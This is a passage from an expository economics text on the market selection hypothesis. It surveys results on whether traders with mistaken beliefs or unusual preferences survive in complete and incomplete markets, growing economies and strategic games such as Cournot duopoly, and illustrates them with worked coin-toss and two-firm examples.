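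She too eventually vanishes if she competes with someone who knew the truth from the start. According to *On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024), under mild assumptions, a strategy survives only if the sum of its squared forecasting errors is finite. After *n* tosses her typical error is about 0.5/√*n*, so its square is about 1/(4*n*), and the sum of these squares grows without limit, though very slowly.

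The same loss can arise between two traders who are both learning. Blume and Easley show that among equally patient Bayesians whose priors include the truth, those who have to estimate more parameters vanish. One trader might estimate a single chance of heads, while another lets the chance depend on the previous toss and so has to estimate two. Both end up forecasting correctly, but the second trader's relative wealth tends to shrink in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of tosses, so it falls tenfold when the number of tosses rises a hundredfold. Selection in this model therefore removes even traders who learn the truth if they lose too much money while learning it.

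*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) examines a Bayesian whose prior is off by a small amount ε. Her share of the market eventually goes to zero, even against fairly crude learners whose only guarantee is that their average shortfall from the best fixed strategy tends to zero. Against a perfect Bayesian, she can expect to hold more than half of the market for a time at most proportional to 1/ε². Small errors can thus last a long time. In the coin market, a trader who always believes the probability is 0.6 typically loses half of his relative wealth in 34 tosses, but one who always believes it is 0.51 takes about 3,500.

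### Economies that grow

The proof relies on the ceiling on total consumption, and most modern economies have grown for two centuries. Without a ceiling everyone's marginal utility can fall towards zero, and attitudes to risk begin to matter. If total consumption grows at rate *g*, Blume and Easley show that the index becomes, apart from a term that is the same for everybody,

ln β − relative entropy − γ × *g*.

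Suppose consumption grows by 2% per toss in the coin market. If the two traders are equally patient, but the accurate one has γ = 4 and the mistaken one has γ = 2, the accurate trader has an extra penalty of about 0.04. This is nearly twice the mistaken trader's penalty for believing the probability is 0.6, so the mistaken trader comes to dominate the market.

The reason has more to do with saving than with risk. A person with a high γ gains little from being richer later than she is now. In a growing economy she will be richer later, so she prefers to consume more today. A high γ therefore works like impatience, even if the future is certain. In a shrinking economy it has the opposite effect and helps a trader survive.

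In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) analysed a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about the average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones vanish, but Yan's calibrations suggest the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs can come to dominate the market.

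Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, gives a formula that includes Yan's model as a special case and shows how small the disadvantage of a wrong belief can be and how slowly it takes effect. An investor who is wrong about the growth rate has a yearly disadvantage equal to half the square of the ratio of his error to the economy's volatility. Suppose growth averages 2% a year with a volatility of 4%, and an investor believes in 2.5%. His disadvantage is (0.005/0.04)²/2 ≈ 0.0078 a year. If everyone has γ = 1, his consumption relative to an accurate investor's typically halves in about 89 years. If everyone has γ = 3, it takes about 266 years. If his γ is lower than everybody else's by just over 0.4, he eventually dominates the market instead of vanishing.

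Muraviev also studied people who care about how their consumption compares with the general standard of living. If γ is above 1, those who care more about it have the advantage in a growing economy. They want to keep up when everyone else gets rich, so they bet more heavily on good times, which can help them outlast investors with more accurate beliefs. With γ = 4 and a moderately strong concern for the standard of living (0.5 on Muraviev's scale), a person invests as if γ were 2.5.

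Over a human lifetime, this is probably the most serious qualification to the theorem. A small difference in γ is enough to offset a moderately wrong belief, and even when nothing offsets it, selection takes generations.

### Accurate prices without accurate traders

In the models so far, prices become accurate because accurate traders end up with the money. In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) found a case in which prices become accurate even though the accurate traders lose everything.

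An urn contains one red ball and one white ball. In each period somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another ball of the same colour. One group of traders sees the contents of the urn before every draw, so they always know the right odds. Each member of the other group believes that the chance of red never changes, but no two of them agree on what it is, and together their beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. They are all wrong, because the odds change after every draw.

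As the urn fills up, each extra ball makes less difference and the proportion of red settles down. It is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1, and the draws behave exactly as if the proportion had been picked at random at the start and then fixed. Somebody in the uninformed group therefore always turns out, by luck, to have believed in the right proportion. Massari shows that the uninformed traders, taken together, behave as if they had correct beliefs. The two groups are equally accurate in total, so which one wins depends on how much each saves.

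If γ is below 1, the uninformed group saves more, because each member expects to make large profits from everybody else's errors and people with a low γ save more when they expect high returns. The informed group's share then tends to zero. With γ = 0.5, the ratio of its consumption to the uninformed group's falls in proportion to 1/√*t*. Within the uninformed group, wealth shifts to the traders whose fixed belief happens to match the proportion at which the urn settles, so prices become accurate too.

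This counterexample is weaker than it looks. The winners are wrong about how the urn works, but their forecasts for the next draw become practically correct, so nobody could profit from their error. The result also needs a continuum of traders, because with finitely many, the chance that one has exactly the right number is zero. If γ is above 1, the uninformed group saves less and vanishes.

### Which preferences survive

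When markets are complete, consumption has a ceiling and traders are equally patient, the theorem implies the reverse of the proposition. Traders with accurate beliefs drive out those with wrong beliefs, while many unusual preferences don't threaten a trader's survival. A more risk-averse trader survives alongside a less risk-averse one if both have accurate beliefs. Like the owner of a firm, a trader can also spend money on yachts or give the same amount to strangers without affecting her survival.

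Impatience does eliminate traders, however, and generosity can have the same effect. Suppose a trader with logarithmic welfare would normally consume 3% of her wealth each period and save the other 97%. If she gives away another 2% out of her savings, she saves only 95%. Her wealth then shrinks by about 2.1% per period relative to that of a trader who makes the same investments but gives nothing. That is slightly faster than the wealth of the trader who wrongly believes the probability is 0.6. She survives only if her gifts come out of the 3% she would otherwise consume.

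Disliking unknown odds can also drive a trader out of the market. Blume and Easley report a result by Condie on traders who consider a range of probabilities and judge each plan by the least favourable of them. If total output is constant, such a trader can avoid all bets and survive, but has no influence on prices. If output fluctuates and the true probabilities lie well inside her range, she vanishes in competition with ordinary traders who know the odds. She either avoids risk and forgoes the reward for bearing it, or takes some risk and invests like someone with a wrong belief.

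The theorem also assumes that traders value an investment only for the consumption it buys. Suppose a third trader knows the coin is fair but puts 60% of his savings on heads because he loves heads, as a football fan loves a team. He makes the same investments as the trader who believes the probability of heads is 0.6, so he loses his wealth at the same rate. Similarly, an investor may avoid a profitable industry because he dislikes it. Traders with preferences about what to own are therefore no safer than traders with wrong beliefs, and in one respect they are worse off, because a mistaken trader can save his remaining wealth by learning the odds, while the trader who loves heads already knows them.

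All these results require that accurate traders can bet against every mistake. In incomplete markets, accurate traders sometimes can't, and traders with wrong beliefs may then drive them out.

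## Markets in which traders with wrong beliefs survive

A missing market can protect a trader with wrong beliefs, but other conditions can do so even when markets are complete.

### Bets that nobody can place

Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset. Each dollar invested in it always returns $2 the next period. One trader knows this, but the other, an optimist, is certain it will return $3. They start equally rich, are equally patient and both have γ = 1/2, which is low enough that they save more when they expect higher returns. With the example's discount factor of about 0.35, the accurate trader saves 25% of his wealth each period and the optimist saves 37.5%. Both receive $2 per dollar saved, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's rises by 50% each period. After ten periods, the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth has fallen from 50% to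 less than 2%.

The accurate trader would like to sell the optimist a claim that pays only if the return is $3, because he would collect a high price for something worthless. The market has no such claim. In a version where the traders are not completely certain, adding the claim makes the market complete, and the optimist does not survive.

The optimist's advantage comes entirely from saving. If both traders had γ = 1, they would save the same fraction and keep their shares of wealth. With γ above 1, the optimist would save less, and the optimist's share would shrink toward zero. A trader who knew that the return was $2, but saved 37.5% because she enjoyed owning the asset, would do as well as the optimist. She would also be safer, because nobody could make money by selling her a claim on a $3 return.

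Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay studied markets where people can hold only money and one risky asset. According to Blume and Easley, Beker and Chattopadhyay found a case in which a patient trader with correct beliefs loses everything. One trader is often ruined in these markets, but beliefs don't determine which one.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, proved more generally that if markets remain incomplete, any trader who survives could also have survived with some belief that never merges with the truth. This holds whatever the traders' discount factors.

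Suppose that next year will bring a boom, a normal year or a slump, each with a chance of one third. The only assets are a bond that always pays $1 and a share that pays $2, $1 or $0. One trader will consume the same amount in all three cases, and wrongly believes that booms and slumps each have a chance of only 5%. She still expects $1 from the share, so she values both assets exactly as an accurate trader would and makes the same trades. To profit from her error, another trader would need an asset that pays only in normal years, or some other way to bet on how likely extreme years are.

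That error survives because it does not affect what she does. Coury and Sciubba also showed that errors that do affect prices can survive. Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility each earn $125 in good years and $80 in bad years, which are equally likely, and can trade only a bond. One knows the odds and has a discount factor of 0.95. The other has a discount factor of 0.93 and believes that the chance of a bad year is 54.9%. Her impatience makes her want to borrow, but her overestimate of the chance of a bad year makes her want to save, and these effects cancel out. So neither trades, and both live on their incomes indefinitely. If she learned the true odds, she would try to borrow, and the interest rate would change.

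This agent would not survive in complete markets, because she is less patient than her rival and her beliefs are less accurate. She survives here only because she never trades, so the example is weak evidence about people who do.

A more recent paper, *Does the Market Anticipate?* (2026), models a market in which some traders infer a risk from data and others disregard it. Under some conditions prices drift towards the status quo, and no optimising trader has a reason to trade against the drift. Without public disclosure, prices can then omit the risk indefinitely, even though some traders know about it.

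Missing markets may benefit people with wrong beliefs by preventing them from making bets that would lose them their wealth. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare market structures when beliefs differ, and describes circumstances in which restrictions such as borrowing limits or transaction costs are desirable.

### Higher returns for taking more risk

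Economists call people who trade on irrelevant information *noise traders*. In 1990 De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than accurate traders because they hold more risk. The model assumed a fixed supply of noise traders, so it couldn't show whether they survive.

In 1991, the same four economists used a second model to study whether noise traders survive. In this model, noise traders underestimate the risk specific to individual assets and therefore take too much of it. Each noise trader's share of wealth eventually falls, but they argued that a lucky few get rich fast enough to raise the whole group's share.

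Blume and Easley replied with a simpler market in which every trader bets on his own coin and a correct bet doubles the stake. Suppose each coin lands heads 60% of the time. Accurate traders with logarithmic utility put 60% of their savings on heads and the rest on tails, while noise traders, who believe the chance of heads is 80%, put 80% on heads and the rest on tails. Leaving consumption aside, an accurate trader's wealth grows by an average of 4% per toss and a noise trader's by 12%. But a noise trader's wealth rises by 60% after heads and falls by 60% after tails. In a typical run, with 60 heads in 100 tosses, the noise trader's wealth shrinks by about 8% per toss, while the accurate trader's grows by 2%.

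The high average depends on extreme luck. Over 100 tosses, about half of the noise traders' expected wealth belongs to those who get at least 86 heads, and only about one trader in 75 million does. An infinite population always contains enough of these traders to raise the group's share, but in a population of any fixed size, eventually no trader is lucky enough, and the group's share tends to zero. Blume and Easley object that the 1991 argument lets the number of traders go to infinity before time does, and no real market has infinitely many traders.

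In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006), Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield found that mistaken traders can significantly affect prices even as their share of wealth becomes negligible. These traders can do so because they bet heavily on events that others consider very unlikely.

The coin market of the previous section illustrates the size of this effect. If the trader who believes a fair coin has a 0.6 chance of heads owns only 1% of all wealth, the price of a $1 claim on heads at the next toss is off by just a tenth of a cent. But a claim that pays if at least 70 of the next 100 tosses are heads costs about seven times what it is worth. The true chance of that outcome is about 0.004%, while the trader thinks it is 2.5%, and with logarithmic utility the price is still the wealth-weighted average of the two.

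### Optimists who save more

In the models so far, γ measures both a trader's dislike of risk and her dislike of consumption that changes over time. *Recursive preferences* separate the two. γ measures only the dislike of risk, and a second number, ψ, measures how readily she postpones consumption when she expects a higher return. In the ordinary theory, ψ must equal 1/γ.

Jaroslav Borovička dropped this restriction in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, published in 2020. He showed that either the accurate trader or the mistaken one may then take over the market, or both may survive. This can happen even if markets are complete and the traders have identical preferences.

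The growing economy of the previous section illustrates all three outcomes. The volatility of growth is *v* = 4% a year, and an optimist overestimates growth by *e* = 0.5 percentage points. While he owns only a small part of the market, standard formulas for portfolio choice give two reasons why his wealth may grow faster or slower than that of accurate traders:

extra return = *e*(1 − 1/γ) − (*e*/*v*)² / (2γ²)

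extra saving = (ψ − 1) × (*e* + (*e*/*v*)² / (2γ)).

The optimist holds more of the risky asset than other people. The first term of the extra return is his reward for this, and the second is the reduction in the long-run growth of his wealth caused by bigger swings. With γ = 3, the extra return is about 0.25% a year. How much of it he saves depends on ψ.

| ψ | Optimist's relative growth when he owns little | Accurate trader's relative growth when she owns little | Long-run outcome |
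|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −0.26% a year | +0.26% a year | The accurate trader takes over |
| 1 | +0.25% a year | +0.10% a year | Both survive |
| 1.5 | +0.63% a year | −0.02% a year | The optimist takes over |

When ψ = 1/3, as in the ordinary theory, the optimist spends an extra 0.51% of his wealth each year because he expects to be rich. That is about twice what he gains from his higher return. When ψ = 1, he saves the same fraction as everybody else and keeps the gain. Both traders then survive, because an accurate trader with little wealth can profit from the prices that optimists set. When ψ = 1.5, the optimist also saves more, because he thinks his investments are unusually good.

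Pessimists don't earn the extra return, but some can survive by saving. A trader who underestimates growth by two percentage points bets against the whole economy and expects to make a lot of money from it. By the same formulas, he saves enough to survive if ψ is above about 2.3.

Economists disagree about whether ψ is above or below 1. According to Borovička, both traders can survive at plausible parameter values when γ is greater than 1/ψ. Recursive preferences are therefore a serious exception to the theorem, because both can survive without anyone being unusually patient or any bet being unavailable. But an investor doesn't have to be mistaken to earn the extra return. With ψ = 1, an investor who knew the true growth rate but liked owning shares could hold the same portfolio and do equally well.

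### When no trader has the right model

Selection in complete markets favours the most accurate trader present, who may not be the one who reasons best. *Market selection and learning under model misspecification* (Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, 2023) compares four ways of learning when every trader's model is wrong. One of its simulations can be described as a coin market in which the true chance of heads is 0.6, but the traders consider only 0.3 and 0.8.

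A Bayesian soon becomes convinced of 0.8, the better of the two values. An under-reacting trader gives 65% weight to his old opinion and 35% to the Bayesian update. He never settles on either value, so his forecasts stay between them and are more accurate than the Bayesian's. A third trader averages the under-reacting trader's last ten forecasts and ends up with all the wealth.

The Bayesian loses his wealth faster than any other trader, including a fourth who remembers only the last toss. The fourth trader puts the chance of heads at 0.66 after heads and 0.41 after tails. The relative entropy between the true probabilities and his forecasts averages about 0.034 per toss, compared with 0.105 for the Bayesian.

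If the true chance of heads is 0.25 instead, the first three traders all settle on 0.3 and survive, while the forgetful one is eliminated. But if results come in streaks, with a 75% chance of heads after heads and only 15% after tails, the forgetful trader owns almost everything in fewer than 100 tosses, because the last toss then helps predict the next.

Bottazzi and colleagues did find a rule that lets a trader survive whatever the truth is, if all traders are equally patient. He treats the other traders as hypotheses and shifts weight between them by Bayes's rule. Like the Bayesian who started with two hypotheses about the coin, he can lose only a limited amount. If he gives another trader an initial weight of a tenth, his wealth relative to that trader's never falls below a tenth of its starting level. This is safer than always copying the current leader, but it requires knowing every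 other trader's forecasts.

Traders with opposite errors can also both survive if they take account of the market price. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* extends the theory of market selection to traders whose beliefs depend partly on a market consensus. Suppose one trader thinks a fair coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, another thinks it has a 0.4 chance, and each averages his own opinion with the price. When the first trader owns nearly everything, a claim that pays $1 on heads trades at close to 60 cents, so the second trader's adjusted forecast is close to 0.5. The second trader is then more accurate and gains wealth until the price comes down. The reverse happens when he becomes the richer one. Both survive and the price tends to return to 50 cents, but a third trader who knew that the coin was fair would drive them both out.

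Traders can survive even if they are wrong about the direction of an effect. In some cases in Muraviev's model, a signal's correlation is positive, and traders who think it is negative survive while traders who overestimate it vanish.

### Mistakes that differ from person to person

Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, argues that rational people are in danger because they all do the same thing. Suppose passengers can choose between a well-maintained ferry and a leaking one. All the rational passengers board the good ferry, while the irrational ones are spread over both. In the unlikely event that the good ferry sinks and the leaking one arrives, only irrational passengers survive.

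In Kuhle's model, entrepreneurs repeatedly choose between technologies A and B. In each round one technology wins, and everybody who chose the other goes out of business. A wins more often, so a rational entrepreneur always chooses it. Each of the other types chooses A with a fixed probability between 0 and 1. Kuhle proves that the rational group is certain to disappear eventually, while some members of every other type always remain.

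If A wins 90% of the time, the rational group has a 52% chance of being eliminated within seven rounds. A million entrepreneurs who choose by tossing a fair coin lose about half their number in every round, whichever technology wins, and are down to about one after 20 rounds. They typically outlast the rational group, but like the noise traders in the 1991 model, they can survive permanently only if their population is infinite.

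Kuhle also describes a capital market in which a fund closes if its return falls below a minimum. Rational managers all hold the same diversified portfolio, so a severe enough crash closes all their funds. Managers who each put everything into a single random asset are individually more likely to fail, but a few of them own an asset that does well in the crash.

Both versions depend on the absence of insurance. Users of A would pay for a contract that kept them in business when B won, and users of B could offer it. In this model, agents who choose on the basis of taste are also as likely to survive as those who choose by mistake. A passenger who takes the leaking ferry because he likes the view has the same chance of arriving as one who takes it because he thinks it is safer.

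### How slowly mistaken traders lose

Yan and Muraviev found that selection is slow in growing economies, and it is even slower when investors make small errors about the stock market. If the market has a volatility of 20% a year and an investor with γ = 1 overestimates its average return by one percentage point, he typically needs about 550 years to lose half of his wealth relative to an accurate investor. He would also be slow to learn from experience, because even after 400 years of data, his error would be only as large as the standard error of the average return.

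Larger errors disappear faster. In the simulations by Bottazzi and colleagues, the winner usually took over within 100 to 200 steps, but the losing forecasts were often wrong by ten or twenty percentage points. Even this takeover would last several generations if each step were a year.

Because selection is this slow, the 1990 model of noise traders is more relevant than its critics suggest. The model fixes the supply of noise traders, which rules out long-run selection, but investors retire and die long before selection would remove them. If each new generation contains as many mistaken investors as the last, their errors can keep affecting prices even though each of them is losing wealth relative to other investors.

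### Do biased people save more?

Several of these exceptions depend on mistaken traders saving more than accurate ones. Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, ran a laboratory experiment to test whether they do. Subjects divided their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the Monty Hall problem.

In the usual version of this problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The player's first choice is right a third of the time, so the chance that the prize is behind the other unopened door is two thirds. Most people think, wrongly, that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

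Most subjects in the main treatment had severely biased beliefs and consumed too much. The minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the optimal amount. Kendall and Oprea conclude that this pattern strongly supports the market selection hypothesis.

A simple calculation suggests that a biased trader could have offset wrong beliefs by saving about 6% more than an unbiased one, for instance 95.2% of wealth instead of 90%. It assumes that traders with logarithmic utility bet repeatedly on where the prize is, and that the biased trader puts the probability at one half when it is two thirds. This error lowers the log growth rate of the trader's wealth by about 0.057 per round, which is the relative entropy between the true and believed probabilities. The biased subjects saved too little, which made their losses worse.

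The experiment is good evidence that bias and high saving do not generally go together. It is less informative about optimists like the one in Blume and Easley's example, who saves more because he expects a high return. People who misjudge a probability puzzle may overspend because they are bad at both tasks.

Real markets also let people decide whether and how much to bet. In experiments with betting markets, auctions and committees, Enke, Graeber and Oprea found that this freedom reduces some errors, leaves others unchanged and makes others worse. It reduces errors when the people who are wrong suspect they may be wrong and hold back.

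### Which exceptions need a market friction

The results on incomplete markets require a friction by definition, since someone must be unable to place a profitable bet. Kuhle's result also requires one, because his entrepreneurs can't insure each other. New financial products could weaken both. The 1990 model of noise traders relies on a constant inflow of mistaken people, which a market without frictions could also have.

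Frictionless markets can still select traders with the wrong model if nobody has the right one, but those traders are safe only until an accurate and equally patient trader arrives. In a growing economy, a mistaken trader can outlast an accurate rival if the mistaken trader has a lower γ. Recursive preferences are the strongest case for the survival of wrong beliefs, because they allow a trader with a lasting error to survive in complete markets against an accurate rival with the same preferences.

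## Games in which rivals react to an agent's preferences

In the theorems on firms and traders, one agent's preferences affect another only through prices. But if two bakeries share a small town, each has reason to care what the other wants. If one baker is known to love baking big batches, the other may bake less, and this may make up for the profit the first baker loses by baking too much.

Economists study such cases with the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) traces to work by Güth and Yaari in 1992. Each agent chooses according to its own preferences. Everyone's choices determine each agent's material payoff, such as profit, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. A preference can therefore spread because of how other agents respond to it.

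### Two firms and a love of output

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. They choose quantities q₁ and q₂, and the product sells at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂. A profit maximiser that expects its rival to make q₂ does best by making (1 − q₂)/2. If both firms follow this rule, each makes 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

If the first firm's owner gets satisfaction worth *b* from each unit produced, on top of the profit, the firm's best quantity becomes (1 + *b* − q₂)/2. A firm that cares only about profit but overestimates demand, expecting a price of 1 + *b* − q₁ − q₂, chooses the same quantity. With *b* = 0.25, the outcome depends on whether the rival sees the bias and adjusts to it.

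| | First firm makes | Rival makes | Price | First firm earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| First firm is biased, rival adjusts | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| First firm is biased, rival stays at 1/3 | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.095 | 0.069 |

If the rival adjusts, the biased firm earns more than it would by maximising profit. The rival knows that the biased firm will produce a large amount, so it cuts its own output, and the biased firm sells more at a price that has fallen only moderately.

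### Why a little bias nearly always pays

In *What to Maximize if You Must* (2004), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved that this example is typical. They considered games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see each other's preferences. In almost every such game, for almost every kind of bias away from payoff maximisation, some degree of the bias raises the player's own payoff. A population that starts with every degree of the bias therefore never converges to pure payoff maximisation.

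In the proof, a small bias *b* lowers the first firm's profit by *b*²/4 if the rival doesn't react, but raises it by (*b* − 2*b*²)/9 overall if the rival does. With *b* = 0.01, the loss is 0.000025 and the gain is about 0.0011, or 1% of profit. The loss is tiny because profit hardly changes near the quantity that maximises it, but that doesn't limit the effect of the rival's response.

The theorem doesn't cover a firm that already runs at full capacity, since a slightly stronger preference for output can't change how much it produces. It also doesn't specify which direction of bias is profitable. In the two-firm example, generosity towards the rival reduces a firm's profit. If the first firm counts half of its rival's profit as its own, it produces only 0.2, the rival expands to 0.4, and they earn 0.08 and 0.16 respectively. A firm that resents its rival's profit as much as it enjoys its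 own produces 0.5 and earns 0.125.

Generosity can raise a firm's own profit when each firm's output helps the other, as with makers of cameras and film. Suppose each firm's price is 1, plus half of the other's output, minus its own output. Two profit maximisers then earn 0.444 each. If one of them counts a fifth of its partner's profit as its own, it produces more, and its partner responds by producing more too. The generous firm then earns 0.446 and its partner earns 0.457.

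A bias that helps one firm can hurt every firm once it spreads. By Heifetz and colleagues' formula, a population of firms competing in pairs with nearly identical products settles at a bias of about 0.2. Each firm then produces 0.4 units and earns only 0.08. A profit maximiser facing such a rival earns even less, 0.071, so the bias persists even though both firms would earn more if neither had it.

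An owner who cares only about profit could use this theorem by hiring a manager who wants the firm to be large. The manager's preference would survive because it raises the owner's profit. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that people could choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human delegate's. The biased firm's advantage comes entirely from commitment, so a profit maximiser that could commit to making 0.5 units would also earn 0.125. Only where firms have no other way to commit does the result count against the claim that markets eliminate agents with non-profit preferences.

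### When rivals can't see the preference

A rival can respond to the biased firm's output without observing its preferences directly. This requires repeated meetings, since strangers who meet only once have no earlier output to observe. If the two firms take turns responding to each other's latest output, the biased firm's output rises from 0.458 to 0.490 to 0.497, and the rival's falls towards 0.25.

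Suppose firms from a large population of profit maximisers meet in random pairs and can't tell who is biased. A firm with *b* = 0.25 always faces a rival that produces 1/3, so it earns 0.095 while nearly all other firms earn 0.111, and firms like it become rarer. He and Libgober (2025) give the general argument in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*. If nobody can tell two groups apart, both face the same mix of opponents. Agents who understand the game and know how others play make the best choice against that mix, so the other group can't earn more.

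Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reached a similar conclusion about games with a finite number of actions. Payoff maximisation is stable when players can't observe each other's preferences. When they can, it is unstable in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected.

In the two-firm example, a rare firm with *b* = 0.25 breaks even if its rivals see the bias in about 53% of meetings. If they see it in only 10% of meetings, the most profitable bias falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, and a firm with so small a bias is a profit maximiser for most practical purposes.

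The quality of the information matters as well as how often it arrives. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences, even if it arrives very rarely, can destabilize a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who changes their action alone becomes worse off. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that all such equilibria are stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. Heifetz and colleagues found that biases survive in a game much like the two-firm example when signals contain a limited amount of random error. A reputation may therefore help a firm a lot if it is moderately accurate, but little if it is vague.

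Hidden preferences can also survive if agents tend to meet others of their own type, even if they cannot recognise one another's type. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* describes the type that evolution then favours, *Homo moralis*. Such an agent maximises a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get if the other player did the same as it does. Suppose one meeting in five is with a firm of the same type and the rest are random. In the two-firm game, the preference that resists invasion then gives a weight of 0.2 to the second payoff. Firms with this preference produce 0.3125 each and earn 0.117, more than profit maximisers earn when they meet each other.

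### Losing profit but gaining on a rival

If a biased firm's rival stays at 1/3, the biased firm loses 14% of its profit and the rival loses 37.5%. This is the "spiteful" behaviour Schaffer described, which lowers a firm's own chance of survival but lowers its competitors' chances more.

Spite can help a firm outlast its direct rival, but not firms in other markets. Suppose there are 1,000 towns with two bakeries each, and one bakery has the bias. It earns 0.095, its neighbour earns 0.069, and the other 1,998 bakeries earn 0.111 each. If bakeries can grow only by reinvesting their own profits in their own towns, the biased bakery overtakes its neighbour. If investors can move money between towns, they take it out of both bakeries. By contrast, the generous firm in the camera and film example earns less than its partner but more than profit maximisers elsewhere, so it loses ground to its partner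 while gaining ground in the whole population.

Spite works less well as the number of firms rises. With *n* profit maximisers in one market, each produces 1/(*n* + 1). If one of them acquires a bias of *b* and the others don't react, its profit falls by *b*²/4, however many firms there are. Each rival's profit falls by *b*/(2(*n* + 1)), which shrinks as *n* rises because each rival sells fewer units at the lower price. With *b* = 0.25, the biased firm's profit falls by 0.0156, while a rival's falls by 0.042 if there are two firms, 0.0156 if there are seven and 0.011 if there are ten. With more than seven firms, the biased firm pushes the price below cost and makes the largest loss because it sells the most. A weaker bias can still put it ahead of its rivals, but only if *b* is below 2/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.02 for 100 firms.

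The advantage that comes from rivals giving way is harder to remove. If nine profit maximisers all see that a tenth firm has a bias of *b* = 0.25 and cut their output, the biased firm takes about a third of the market and earns 0.022 instead of 0.008. This is possible only because the example doesn't limit the firm's size. If limited capacity keeps every firm small compared with the market, no firm can move the price noticeably, so rivals have nothing to react to. The theorem on price-taking firms then applies again, and the bias only lowers the firm's profit.

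### Mistakes that observation doesn't correct

In the second row of the table, a firm that overestimates demand does as well as one that values output for its own sake, but it should soon notice its error because it expects a price of 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.50 and gets 0.25. He and Libgober describe a related mistake that prices never reveal.

The firms in this model don't know how strong demand is, and they estimate it from prices that vary randomly around an average. In the two-firm example, the most profitable error is to believe that one more unit of output lowers the price by 0.5, when it really lowers it by 1. A firm with this error produces 0.5 units, its rival produces 0.25, and the average price is 0.25. The mistaken firm infers from this price that the price at zero output would be 0.625, because 0.625 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.25. Its forecasts are then right on average, so it has no reason to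 revise its beliefs. It earns 0.125, while each firm would earn 0.111 if both had correct beliefs.

Unlike a firm with a fixed taste, the mistaken firm also adapts to how common its error is. When every firm shares the error, they all conclude that the first unit would sell for 0.6, and each produces 0.4. The error thus has the same effect as a love of output of 0.25 when it is rare and 0.2 when it is universal, which happen to be the most profitable biases in those two situations.

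He and Libgober proved that in some environments, mistaken agents can invade a population with correct beliefs only if they learn from experience. In their example, agents play one of two games, with equal probability, and have to work out from the results which one it is. The invaders falsely believe that the result depends only on their own action, so they stick to one action in each game, and their opponents adapt to it. The invaders earn 0.3 in the first game and 0.5 in the second, while agents with correct beliefs earn 0.3 and 0.4. An invader with a single fixed belief can't be sure of averaging more than 0.325, less than the 0.35 that agents with correct beliefs average.

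Some errors benefit the people who make them only when many others share them. In one game, two partners each invest a little or a lot. With one set of payoffs that fits He and Libgober's conditions, both earn 2 if both invest little and 2.5 if both invest a lot. If only one invests a lot, that partner earns 0.5 and the other earns 3. Each partner therefore always earns more by investing little. Suppose one group overestimates how much the partners' investments reinforce each other. While the group is small, its members invest a lot while their partners invest little, and they earn 0.5. Once the group is dominant, its members invest a lot with each other and earn 2.5. They also learn to invest little with outsiders, who earn only 2. A population with either set of beliefs can therefore resist a few entrants with the other.

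Small changes in what agents know can determine whether an error helps them. He and Libgober's *Higher-Order Beliefs and (Mis)learning from Prices* studies pairs of firms that each receive private information about demand. Some firms exaggerate how similar their rival's information is to their own. After good news, such a firm expects its rival to produce a lot, and when the price is higher than it expected, it concludes that output hardly affects the price. It then competes more aggressively, which raises its profit. But if the firm already knows how output affects the price, the same exaggeration lowers its profit. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, a 2022 version of their paper on misspecified learning, shows that the exaggeration also hurts firms that learn from prices if they meet only firms with the same error.

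Evolution can also favour accurate expectations in games. In *Conjectural variations and evolutionary stability*, Müller and Normann (2002) let two firms hold different expectations about how a rival will respond to them. Only expectations that correctly anticipate the rival's behaviour are evolutionarily stable.

These games provide some of the best support for the claim that markets spare agents with wrong beliefs, because the mistaken firms compete directly with well-informed ones and still earn more. But opponents have to recognise which group an agent belongs to. He and Libgober give the example of hedge funds, which advertise their trading philosophies to clients, though few people or firms make their mistaken beliefs so visible.

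### Impostors

A firm that pretends to love output can do better than one that really does. If its rival expects it to produce 0.5, the rival produces 0.25. The impostor then produces only 0.375 and earns 0.141, compared with 0.125 for a sincere firm. As impostors spread, rivals stop cutting their output in response, and the sincere firm's profit falls to 0.095. Ao and Wu report that Robert Frank recognised this problem in 1987, when he argued that a conscience can serve as a commitment. In 2011, Robson and Samuelson argued that any successful signal attracts imitators, which may lead to an endless cycle of new signals and imitators.

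An impostor finds the pretence harder to keep up when firms meet repeatedly, because the rival can see that it produces 0.375. Lying may also reduce the liar's payoff. In a version of Heifetz and colleagues' model, a signal reduces an agent's payoff more the further it is from the truth, and the population still ends up with a bias.

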